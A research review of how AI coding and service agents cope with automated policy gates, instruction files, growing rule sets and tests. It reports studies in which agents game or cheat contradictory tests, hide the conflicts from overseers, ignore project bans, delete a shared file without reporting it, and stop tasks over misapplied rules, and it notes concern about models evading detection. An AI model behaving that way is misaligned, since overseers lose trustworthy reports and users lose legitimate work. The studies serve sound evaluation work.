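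*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of refusals by itself. Five Qwen models served simulated customers, and a program blocked any action that broke company policy. In one version, the program reported only that the action had not gone ahead. In the other, it named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the hint, blocked actions fell from 983 to 719, and refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. The effect on whole tasks was less clear. Agents succeeded in 72.7% of tasks without the program, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints, and the two-point gain from hints could be chance.

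Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, found a similar saving with GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as airline agents. Their checker, PolicyGuard, is a second model that reads the whole conversation before the agent changes a booking and, if it blocks the change, names the missing step. They compared it with ToolGuard, which uses ordinary code and returns fixed error messages. On tasks that required a change, conversations without a checker took about 20 turns. ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8 turns, and PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to "blind retries" after the fixed messages, but part of it must come from PolicyGuard blocking fewer actions. With GPT 5.4, it blocked 44% of attempted changes, compared with 74% for ToolGuard.

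PolicyGuard even raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 handled correctly in all four attempts, from 46% to 58%. The whole gain came from requests that the agent should refuse, so this gate helped the agent do its job, while the restrictions in Terminal-Bench only hindered it. The extra model use cost at most two cents per task. The delay was more noticeable, at 13 seconds per task with GPT 5.4 and 45 with Gemini. A smaller checking model removed nearly all of the delay for GPT 5.4, but the share of tasks handled correctly in all four attempts fell to 52%.

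The checker could also be too literal. It once blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because the customer had not answered with the single word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without the checker and in one of four with it.

Explaining a violation to an agent helps little if the agent can't act on the explanation. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models a checker that criticised each improper action and let the agent revise it up to three times. With the larger model, the checker caught up to 94% of improper actions. Yet agents completed at most about 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and they did no better without the checker. More attempts would not have helped, because over 95% of the rejections were single ones, and when an agent did fail three times in a row, the checker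 gave the same reason each time. Sah and colleagues want checkers to suggest a specific way to recover, but the agents' weakness looks like the larger problem.

The "tax" in Sah and colleagues' title is extra token use. Agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one. Not all of the increase comes from checking, because the agents with a checker also had a separate planning stage that the others lacked. Sah and colleagues also compared a checker that knew the company's detailed rules with one that applied only general rules. Token use differed by 6% or less, so most of the overhead came from adding the stages rather than from the detail of the rules.

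### When a message makes the agent stop

Bad advice in an error message can do more harm than no advice. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied messages from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Programmers wrote many of these messages for other programmers, who can open a terminal or edit a settings file, but an agent that can only call a fixed list of tools can do neither.

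Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models with such a list. When a login had expired and the error message stated only the cause, the agents logged in again and completed 82% of the tasks. When the message also told them to run a terminal command, they completed 45%. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models in the test, fell from 75% to 6%, even though its list included the login tool. In most of its failed runs, it left the user to fix the problem. It also used less than half as many tokens as it did with the first message, so the worse message would appear to save money.

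When a permission was missing, which is the closest case to a gate, no agent recovered if the message gave only the cause. The recovery rate was 28% when the message included "Please re-authorize to continue" and 53% when it named the login tool.

These agents stopped readily, while the agents in Terminal-Bench almost never did. This is most likely because a terminal offers far more workarounds than a short list of tools, but the models and tasks also differed. Either way, an overseer who tightens a rule should test its refusal messages on the agents that will read them, and again when a new model arrives. GPT-6 Astra dropped 69 points because of one misplaced sentence, compared with only 18 for the older GPT-5.5.

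The repair can be cheap. Xu and Wu had a small model delete the advice from the messages about expired logins, and the recovery rate returned to 82%. Running the same instruction on 949 messages from real servers cost nine cents.

### Which costs approach zero

An agent spends almost nothing on model use when it has a permitted way to satisfy the rule and can find it. Drafting a fix, rerunning a check or producing evidence each costs a few cents, or a few dollars on harder tasks. A rule that is impossible to satisfy is faulty, and it can multiply the cost many times over, as it did for Grok 4.5.

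Agents reduce the time compliance takes less than they reduce its other burdens. On tasks where the usual solution stopped working, even successful runs took 36% longer at the strict level. This delay matters a good deal when a customer is waiting for an answer, though it matters little for work that runs overnight.

The cost of failed work stays well above zero, because a person has to finish the job or the company has to do without it. People also have to make the rules possible to satisfy by deciding which websites to allow, looking for permitted routes, correcting checks that search the wrong folder and noticing when an error message misleads agents. Most of this work is done once per rule, so its cost per task depends on how often the rule applies. If an engineer on $100 an hour spends three hours repairing a check, that adds three cents per task over 10,000 tasks and $30 per task over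 ten. Other human work recurs with every round of compliance, since even a largely automated audit takes people hours.

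## Do agents keep up as rules multiply and grow more detailed?

The agents on Terminal-Bench faced the same few restrictions on every task. An overseer who finds that compliance takes little work has a reason to add many more rules, and will usually prefer exact ones because a program can check them.

A rule can be worded so exactly that it applies even where it serves no purpose. Django, a framework for building websites, requires contributors to test that a value is true with assertIs(x, True), not assertTrue(x). Python's assertTrue also accepts values that count as true, such as the number 7, so the required form catches more mistakes. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose patch passed every test but broke this rule by using assertTrue(all(...)). Python's "all" function can only return True or False, so the required form would have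 caught nothing extra in that line. Django could add an exception for functions like "all", but that would make the rule longer, and someone would have to keep the list of functions up to date.

A check can also be too lenient. The machine-learning library scikit-learn requires contributors to list outgoing functions in its reference manual. Dang and colleagues' check for this rule tests whether a change edits the list, but not whether it adds the right name. They label 529 of their 823 checks as approximate, meaning that the check looks for a visible sign that the rule was followed. Some of these are still very accurate. Django wants the notes that accompany code changes to be in the past tense, so the check looks for a verb ending in "-ed" or one of 118 irregular forms. On 3,661 notes, its results matched a reader's judgment 99.6% of the time.

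### Rules for five cents each

Exact rules used to take so long to write that people wrote fewer of them. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn four policy documents into machine-readable rules. The documents were a portion of the EU AI Act, the American health-privacy rule HIPAA, a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and Microsoft's internal AI standard. A model reads each paragraph and fills in a form stating who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. Other steps check for errors, repair them and merge duplicates.

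The work cost about $20 for 385 rules, or roughly five cents per rule. Experienced people need five to eight minutes per rule, or 32 to 51 hours for the full set. When Datla and colleagues enforced three of the HIPAA rules on an AI assistant, the share of its answers that broke those rules fell from 34% to 5% over 60 prompts, most of which they had designed to provoke violations.

The low price makes it tempting to enforce whatever is easy to check. Datla and colleagues' system classified 86% of the HIPAA rules as testable, but only 33% of those from the AI Act. A company that automated only the testable third and considered itself compliant would leave out most of what that part of the Act requires.

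The system also sometimes drops qualifiers and blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". For example, it could turn "should consider an outside review" into "shall have an outside review", making the company's rules stricter without anyone deciding to. To catch such changes, a person would have to read all 385 rules. At a minute each, that would take over six hours, far more time than the $20 would pay for.

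### What agents did with 823 policies

Dang and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-CC, in a similar way. Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects and extracted 1,759 requirements. Removing advice, duties that fall on other people and anything a program couldn't check left 823 policies, and the model wrote a small checking program for each. Two experienced engineers inspected 150 of these programs and accepted 87.2%.

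Dang and colleagues had agents fix 500 real bugs and prepare each fix as a pull request. They tested four models in two harnesses and told the agents where to find the project's policies and to consult them before starting. Success rates ranged from 75% to 94%, but the agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied to their work. They tried to open a policy document in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved policy text in 12.6%.

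The agents could not make up for this with good general habits, because the policies differ between projects. Only 12 of the 823 policies had a close counterpart in another project. Some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the note that accompanies a change, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

When Dang and colleagues put the policies in a local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 points on average, to about 66%, while task success barely changed. The file helped most with arbitrary project conventions. In one harness, compliance with rules about commits (saved changes and their notes) rose from 63% to 90%, but compliance with programming style rules rose only from 84% to 86%, since the models already wrote in the usual style. Compliance stayed lowest, at 31%, for rules about AI-assisted contributions, most of which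 require disclosure or a human's involvement.

Faulty checkers explain some of the violations. An average of 22.6 policies applied in each run. If the engineers' verdicts hold for the whole set, they would have rejected the checkers for about three of those policies. But compliance changes by less than five points when only the 294 exact checks are counted, so poor approximations can't account for most of the result. The models tested, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, are cheaper models, and stronger ones may well do better.

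About half of the violations in successful runs were in how the agent worked, such as committing without running the tests first. Checking only the finished change would miss them. To enforce such rules, an overseer has to record what the agent does or make the system run the tests itself.

### Adding a step and giving up the task

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares rules that require an agent to do more work with rules that require it to stop. It uses 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI. Some projects ban AI contributions, and others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or have a human do a step such as opening the pull request.

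Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. Yang and colleagues then tried a general reminder, the rule quoted verbatim in a file that the agent loads automatically, and a single feedback message after the work that named the violated clause and asked the agent to fix its submission. This table shows compliance before and after the feedback message.

| Agent's model | Disclosure | Required checks | Refusing banned work |
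|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% → 81% | 54% → 97% | 0% → 13% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% → 55% | 4% → 100% | 0% → 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% → 96% | 92% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% → 97% | 42% → 90% | 0% → 23% |

Yang and colleagues summarise the recovery on disclosure and checks as 77–100%, but it was less even than this range implies. Only feedback improved compliance with the required checks, while reminders and quotations had almost no effect. GPT-5.3-Codex reached just 55% on disclosure because it often named the wrong company, in some cases signing its work as Claude. A checker that looked only for a disclosure would have passed those submissions. In other runs, agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved.

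Bans were much harder to enforce. Even when the ban was quoted word for word, three of the four agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in only three of 30 runs. When told afterwards to withdraw the work, GPT-5.5 kept it every time. Rules that reserve a step for a human worked no better, except that DeepSeek's agent complied in three of nine cases after feedback. The evidence on these rules is thin, with only nine or ten runs per agent.

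Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. The results fit that conclusion, but the test also set two authorities against each other, because the user had asked for a fix that the project had forbidden. An agent might obey an instruction to hold back if it came from the user.

Some evidence suggests it would. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied the rules in his own repository, one of which tells agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline is near. During an experiment, the computer's clock made old deadlines look imminent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined one task in all six runs because of this rule, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined it in three of six. These models are newer than the ones Yang and colleagues tested, so who wrote the rule may not be the only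 reason for the difference.

Cheap labour makes it easier to require an extra test, but a ban still prevents just as much work. Overseers also can't yet rely on an agent to refuse its own task when a ban forbids it. Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as a check that blocks the merge or a program that closes AI-written pull requests.

### One rule in four wordings

The wording of a rule also affects whether agents follow it. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, requiring a short marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. They wrote the rule as a direct order, as an order with a reason, as a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and as a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). A session counted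 as compliant only if every such function had the marker.

| Model | Direct order | With a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. The other three did worse with the condition than with either kind of order, although all four sentences require the same thing. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether it applies.

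If they are right, making rules more detailed has a drawback, because the usual fix for an over-specified rule is to add a condition or an exception. But only one sentence represented each style, so the particular words may matter more than the style. The best wording also depended on the model. Giving a reason tripled compliance for gpt-oss-120b and cut it by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5, so rules, like refusal messages, need retesting with each new model.

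### How many rules at once?

Even a very reliable agent will break some rule if there are enough of them. If an agent follows each rule 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow every rule in 82% of cases when there are 10 rules and in 45% when there are 40.

Real models do worse than this arithmetic suggests, because they follow each rule less reliably as more rules are added. In Eliav (2026), *Prompt Design at Scale*, five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules covered matters such as length and the closing sentence, and the rest named words to include or avoid. The table compares the share of Claude Sonnet 5's essays that followed every rule with the share expected if the model had kept following each rule as reliably as it did when there were ten, again assuming independent failures.

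| Number of rules | Perfect essays | Expected at constant reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

No more than 2% of any model's essays were perfect under 80 rules, even though the average rule was easier than in smaller sets. The five harder rules made up half of the smallest set but only a sixteenth of the set of 80.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 harder constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all of them less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer. Having a model plan its answer first made no difference, and letting it correct itself or try five times helped it handle only one or two more constraints.

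Researchers disagree about the cause. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so only better compliance with each rule would help, however cleverly the rules were selected. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the failures to interference between instructions and recommends rewriting the whole set once before using it, at least for smaller models. An overseer can try this, but it probably won't be enough for a set of 80 rules.

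*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), a study of real coding sessions, seems to contradict all this. It measured how often Claude Code followed one rule in instruction files of 25 to 500 lines. The rule required a marker comment much like the one in the wording study. Compliance was 60% with the shortest file and 64% with the longest, a difference that could be due to chance. Moving the rule within the file or contradicting it in another file had no detectable effect either.

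The results are compatible if the difficulty depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of work. All 80 of Eliav's rules applied to one essay. Most of the extra lines in McMillan's files described the project in general, and he measured compliance with one rule, not the chance of satisfying all of them. SWE-CC lies in between, because only about a quarter of a project's policies applied in any one run. A company with 500 rules, of which five apply to any given change, may therefore have less trouble than a company with 40 rules that all apply to every change.

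McMillan did find that the agent complied more often when it built a new page (71%) than when it reworked an existing one (45%). Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 6% with each additional function, though not steadily. Repeating the rules late in a long job may help. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which models had to follow up to six requirements over a long conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points.

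Automated checks are a better way around the limit, because the agent no longer has to remember every rule while it works. It can write the code, run the linter and fix the problems it reports. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%. This is a reason to enforce strict rules through checks rather than long documents, although each check must then be accurate enough to be worth obeying.

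The evidence is less clear on whether written instructions harm the main task. McMillan cites ETH Zurich research that found instruction files tended to lower task success and raised costs by over 20%. In SWE-CC, supplying the policies left success almost unchanged.

### Why rules pile up

Instruction files grow because adding a rule is easier than removing one. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 software repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

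People rarely removed instructions one by one. Two thirds of all removals came in rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file, after which the file started growing again. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first rewrite and found that they grew 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after.

An instruction also became less likely to be deleted as it got older. If rules mostly became outdated, one would expect older ones to be deleted more often. Chakrabarti argues that people forget why a rule is there and don't dare to remove it. Testing the rules one at a time doesn't show which ones can safely be removed together, because two rules may prevent the same mistake. Removing either one does no harm, but removing both brings the mistake back. A complete test would have to try every combination, and 39 rules have about 550 billion.

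Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw the same growth on a small scale. His repository holds his job applications, language study and paperwork, and three AI tools edit it daily. His policy was to turn every repeatable agent mistake into a rule or a check. In 18 days the rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366. He cut it by about a third, but within three weeks it had grown back by 27%. A limit on the length of the main instruction file made that file shorter, but the rules moved to other files.

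The checks also caused problems. One blocked dangerous commands by searching for their text, so it also stopped a harmless edit to a document that quoted such a command. The same false positive happened again weeks later.

### Testing whether a rule can go

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether his fixes were still necessary by recreating five past mistakes in copies of the repository, with and without the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times under each condition and finished four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the mistake didn't occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the fix was a check that caught outdated counts in the documentation. The agent left wrong numbers in all three runs without the check, but in neither of the two runs it completed with the check.

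This evidence that rules are useless is weaker than it sounds. In one of the three cases, a written ban on the same mistake stayed in place when he removed the automated check. In another, the agent never came close to running the dangerous command that the fix was meant to block. So only one case tested how an agent behaves without a written rule, and it used a different model from the ones that had made the original mistakes.

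Even so, the method is cheap. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. Three clean runs prove little, since an agent that makes a mistake more than half the time could still produce them. As with the pathogen evaluation tool, ruling out a 1% failure rate would take about 300 clean runs, or around $35 at the same price. Ruling out a mistake that happens once in 10,000 runs would cost about $3,500 per rule.

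Deletion tests therefore suit rules against frequent, minor mistakes but can mislead when applied to rules against rare disasters. Nothing in the replays triggered the check on dangerous commands, but in 74 ordinary sessions it blocked 13 of 19 attempts to delete whole folders and all four attempts to force-overwrite the shared history. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deleting instructions and exempting those that matter for safety.

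Testing a rule is easier if someone has recorded why it exists. Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's sample give a reason. He had AI maintainers revise instructions over 51 rounds, and some of them left comments telling their successors which failure had prompted each instruction. The maintainers who left comments ended up with 1% more instructions than a reference set, and those who didn't ended up with 211% more. The comments kept the list short, but both versions satisfied only 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with 86% for the reference set.

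In a smaller test on 11 real cases, the projects' own rewrites cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and compliance with what the projects wanted fell from 42% to 38%. An AI maintainer with reconstructed reasons cut the same files less, to 92 instructions, and compliance rose to 44%. Careful pruning seems to work better than large cuts, though it leaves far more instructions to read.

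Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model version made a rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. An overseer could also let the rule expire on that date unless someone renews it, and renewal should depend on a new test rather than a written justification. A new test would show little about a rule against a rare disaster, so the overseer could drop that rule's expiry date and ask a person to review its false positives every few months.

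## Does passing a check mean its purpose was served?

A programmer who can't get a change past a check after two or three attempts usually stops and asks what is wrong. An agent may make fifty attempts in an afternoon. Suppose a check lets through 2% of bad changes, and each attempt is a new bad change. The chance that at least one gets through is about 6% after three attempts and 64% after fifty. The agent is therefore far more likely than the programmer to find a gap between what the same check tests and what it is for. In the model from the first section, this lowers q, the share of the rules' possible benefit that they deliver.

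### Measured and unmeasured work

A measure loses its usefulness once people aim at it, a general problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Rozenshtein raised this problem about automated compliance. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain one way this happens. An employee has several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a programmer divides effort between raising test coverage, which the employer measures, and working out what the tests should verify, which the employer can't see. Call these efforts x and y. The programmer takes pride in both, worth 6 per unit, and earns a bonus of b per unit of x. Effort is tiring, and effort on one task makes the other more tiring.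 The programmer's net gain is

6x + 6y + bx − (x² + y² + xy)/2

The gain is largest when a little more effort on either task would bring in as much as it costs, so 6 + b = x + y/2 and 6 = y + x/2. For bonuses up to 6, the solution is x = 4 + 4b/3 and y = 4 − 2b/3. Tests catch faults only if they both run the code and verify something, so let the employer's benefit be x times y.

| Bonus b | Effort on coverage (x) | Effort on what to verify (y) | Total effort | Benefit (xy) |
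|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small bonus helps the employer, but with a bonus of 3, the programmer works 25% harder than with none and the employer gains nothing. With a bonus of 6, the programmer's tests run a lot of code but verify none of it. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to reward the measurable task only weakly, or to give the two tasks to different people.

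The analogy with an AI agent fails on one point, because an agent doesn't tire. Unless time or budget is limited, its work on coverage doesn't reduce its other work. Without the xy term in the formula, y would stay at 6 no matter how large the bonus was.

An agent's training and instructions play the role that pride plays for a programmer. If training mostly rewarded passing tests, the agent may give very little weight to work the tests don't measure, and stop as soon as the check passes. However, an overseer can sometimes change that weight by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, which rarely works as well with human staff.

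### Full coverage, no faults found

In the delivery-charge example, suppose orders of $50 or more ship free and smaller ones cost $5 to deliver. One test runs the calculation for a $30 order and another for an $80 order, but neither checks the result. Together they run every line of the code, so coverage is 100%, but they would still pass if the code calculated a charge of $500 for delivery.

*Mutation testing* exposes such tests by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If no test fails on a copy, the tests have missed its fault. Suppose the tool makes four copies of the delivery calculation. One charges small orders $6, one charges large orders $1, one swaps the two prices, and one charges for an order of exactly $50.

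| Tests | Coverage | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Run the $30 and $80 orders and verify nothing | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| Also verify that they cost $5 and $0 | 100% | 3 of 4 |
| Also verify that a $50 order costs $0 | 100% | 4 of 4 |

This is how Böckeler found the thirteen undetected faults in her dashboard project.

Mutation testing can be slow. If the tests take a minute, running them on 1,000 altered copies of the program, one after another, takes almost 17 hours. Some planted changes also don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them. A rule that demanded a perfect score would then be impossible to satisfy honestly.

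It also compares the tests only with the code as written. If the shop wanted free delivery from $60 and the agent wrote $50 by mistake, an agent told to catch every planted fault would add a test confirming that a $50 order ships free. The score would be perfect, but the shop would lose the delivery charge on every order between $50 and $60.

### The dispute over coverage

In Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* (June 2026), Jenn Cooper, the software company's chief technology officer, argues that tests in general verify that code still does what it did before, but not whether that behavior was right in the first place. She is replying to Garry Tan, an investor who wants 90% test coverage on every pull request without exception.

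She thinks agents make this limit more serious because they copy poor patterns as well as good ones, which OpenAI's team also found. A poor pattern can pass its tests and look reasonable by itself. The tests written around it then make it harder to remove, so requiring high test coverage can keep poor patterns in the code.

Defenders of coverage can reply that they never promised good design. Willison, in *First run the tests*, argues that code nobody has run works only by luck, and that agents have removed the excuse that tests take too long to write. Krenzel claims only that full coverage makes the agent demonstrate what each line does. His team at Logic also encourages tests for as many scenarios as possible, even if they rerun the same lines, but doesn't measure this. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, Logic measures the task that is easier to measure and relies on encouragement for the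 one closer to the check's purpose.

Cooper agrees that tests are necessary, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much a coverage threshold achieves. A threshold reliably finds code that no test has run. Raising it from 90% to 100% finds more such code but doesn't make the existing tests better at catching mistakes.

Forestwalk responds by adding checks on the program's structure. One stops a particular kind of code from calling an AI model, because such calls could pile up and freeze a customer's live meeting. Others limit things like the number of outside packages or the amount of code a user's browser has to download.

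These checks had the same weakness at first, because agents over-optimised whatever number a check exposed. An agent told only to shrink the download may delete helpful text or the labels that screen readers read aloud to blind users. Forestwalk rewrote the error messages to include a question about whether the growth was accidental, a list of what the agent must not sacrifice, and instructions for justifying intentional growth. Cooper says this helped, and Pike (2026), in *Link*, says such checks have impressed him so far, but neither gives figures.

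### Tests that contradict the task

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly, so researchers have designed tests that can't be passed honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and either changed one expected answer in the tests or added a test that contradicted another. They told models to follow the written description of the task, so any pass meant the model had cheated. When one answer was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles.

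Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested newer models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used the puzzles from ImpossibleBench. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simple tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. For example, one function had to ignore punctuation when recognising palindromes, but one test passed only if it rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The table shows how often agents cheated. Ghosh's figures cover only tasks with one changed answer.

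| Model | Ghosh | Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in one experiment and cheated on almost half of the tasks in the other. The experiments used different tasks and instructions, so a model's cheating rate in one experiment is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

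"Cheating" may also be too harsh a word for some of this behavior. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the description, but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent that satisfied the wrong test may have guessed which instruction mattered more. When they added a sentence saying that the description took priority, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

Silence about the conflict is harder to excuse. The three models that cheated in the original experiment clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of attempts, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%. An overseer who sees only that the tests passed would not learn that one of them is wrong. Asking the agent may be enough to find out. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats during the work, but admitted every one when Ghosh asked them for a final report.

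These experiments only partly support the worry about endless retries, because an agent that can read the tests may not need many attempts to find a way to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models resubmit after a failure raised honest passes on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, and cheating on its contradictory version from 33% to 38%. But Ghosh found that agents usually cheated early, and that a run of failures did not make cheating more likely. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent fitted its first version of the code to the wrong test before running any tests.

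Most real tasks don't have contradictory tests, so the share of false passes in ordinary work should be much lower than these rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have a wrong test, and an agent honestly completes 90% of the others. If it cheats on 43% of the faulty tasks, as Sonnet did, about one pass in 40 is false. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 86%, about one pass in 20 is false.

### Cheating when an honest solution exists

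Agents also cheat on tasks that they could in principle complete honestly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each run audited. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested on hard programming problems tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. It attributes this to training in environments where the answers were easy to find.

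The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

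Small differences in this ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than checker gaming. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

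Even so, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. An overseer can't decide how far to trust a gate without knowing which model it will check. A company might tighten its rules after good results with one model, then switch to a cheaper one and get many more false passes under the same rules. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, says cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability. More capable models therefore won't necessarily cheat more.

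METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that much lower rates of observed misbehaviour in future models may mean the models have learned to evade detection. It thinks ordinary tests before release can't show whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

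An agent can also pass a check honestly and still do work that falls short. In a study of older models, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench bugs. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes. METR treated that figure as 100% and scaled the agents' results by the same factor.

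On this scale, the agents scored about 24 points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

This doesn't mean that q was one half, since an untidy change that fixes the bug still delivers most of what the test was for. The agents also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind the current ones. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

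Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so a person's approval is also a noisy measure of quality.

Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's judgement in the grading. The coding company Cognition launched one, FrontierCode, in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an early version combined tests hidden from the agent with criteria written by maintainers, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and project conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

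By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which grades with tests, reports that the leading models solve about 99% of its tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the 50-point gap can't all be due to the grading. METR's comparison shows the effect of grading more clearly, because tests and people graded the same changes.

### When stricter checks widen the gap

Raising a threshold or making a test more exact can make a task impossible for an agent to complete honestly. OpenAI, writing about coding benchmarks, notes that tests taken from real pull requests can be so strict that they reject correct solutions, because they were written to validate one particular change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a plain mistake in the checker. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed 44 runs because the old grading program could not install its hidden tests over a file that the agent had also edited. After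 the repair, no run failed for that reason.

Such a failure lowers a score in a benchmark, but in daily work the agent still has to pass the check somehow, which puts it in much the same position as the agents in the impossible-task experiments. An over-specified check therefore blocks good work and gives agents a reason to cheat.

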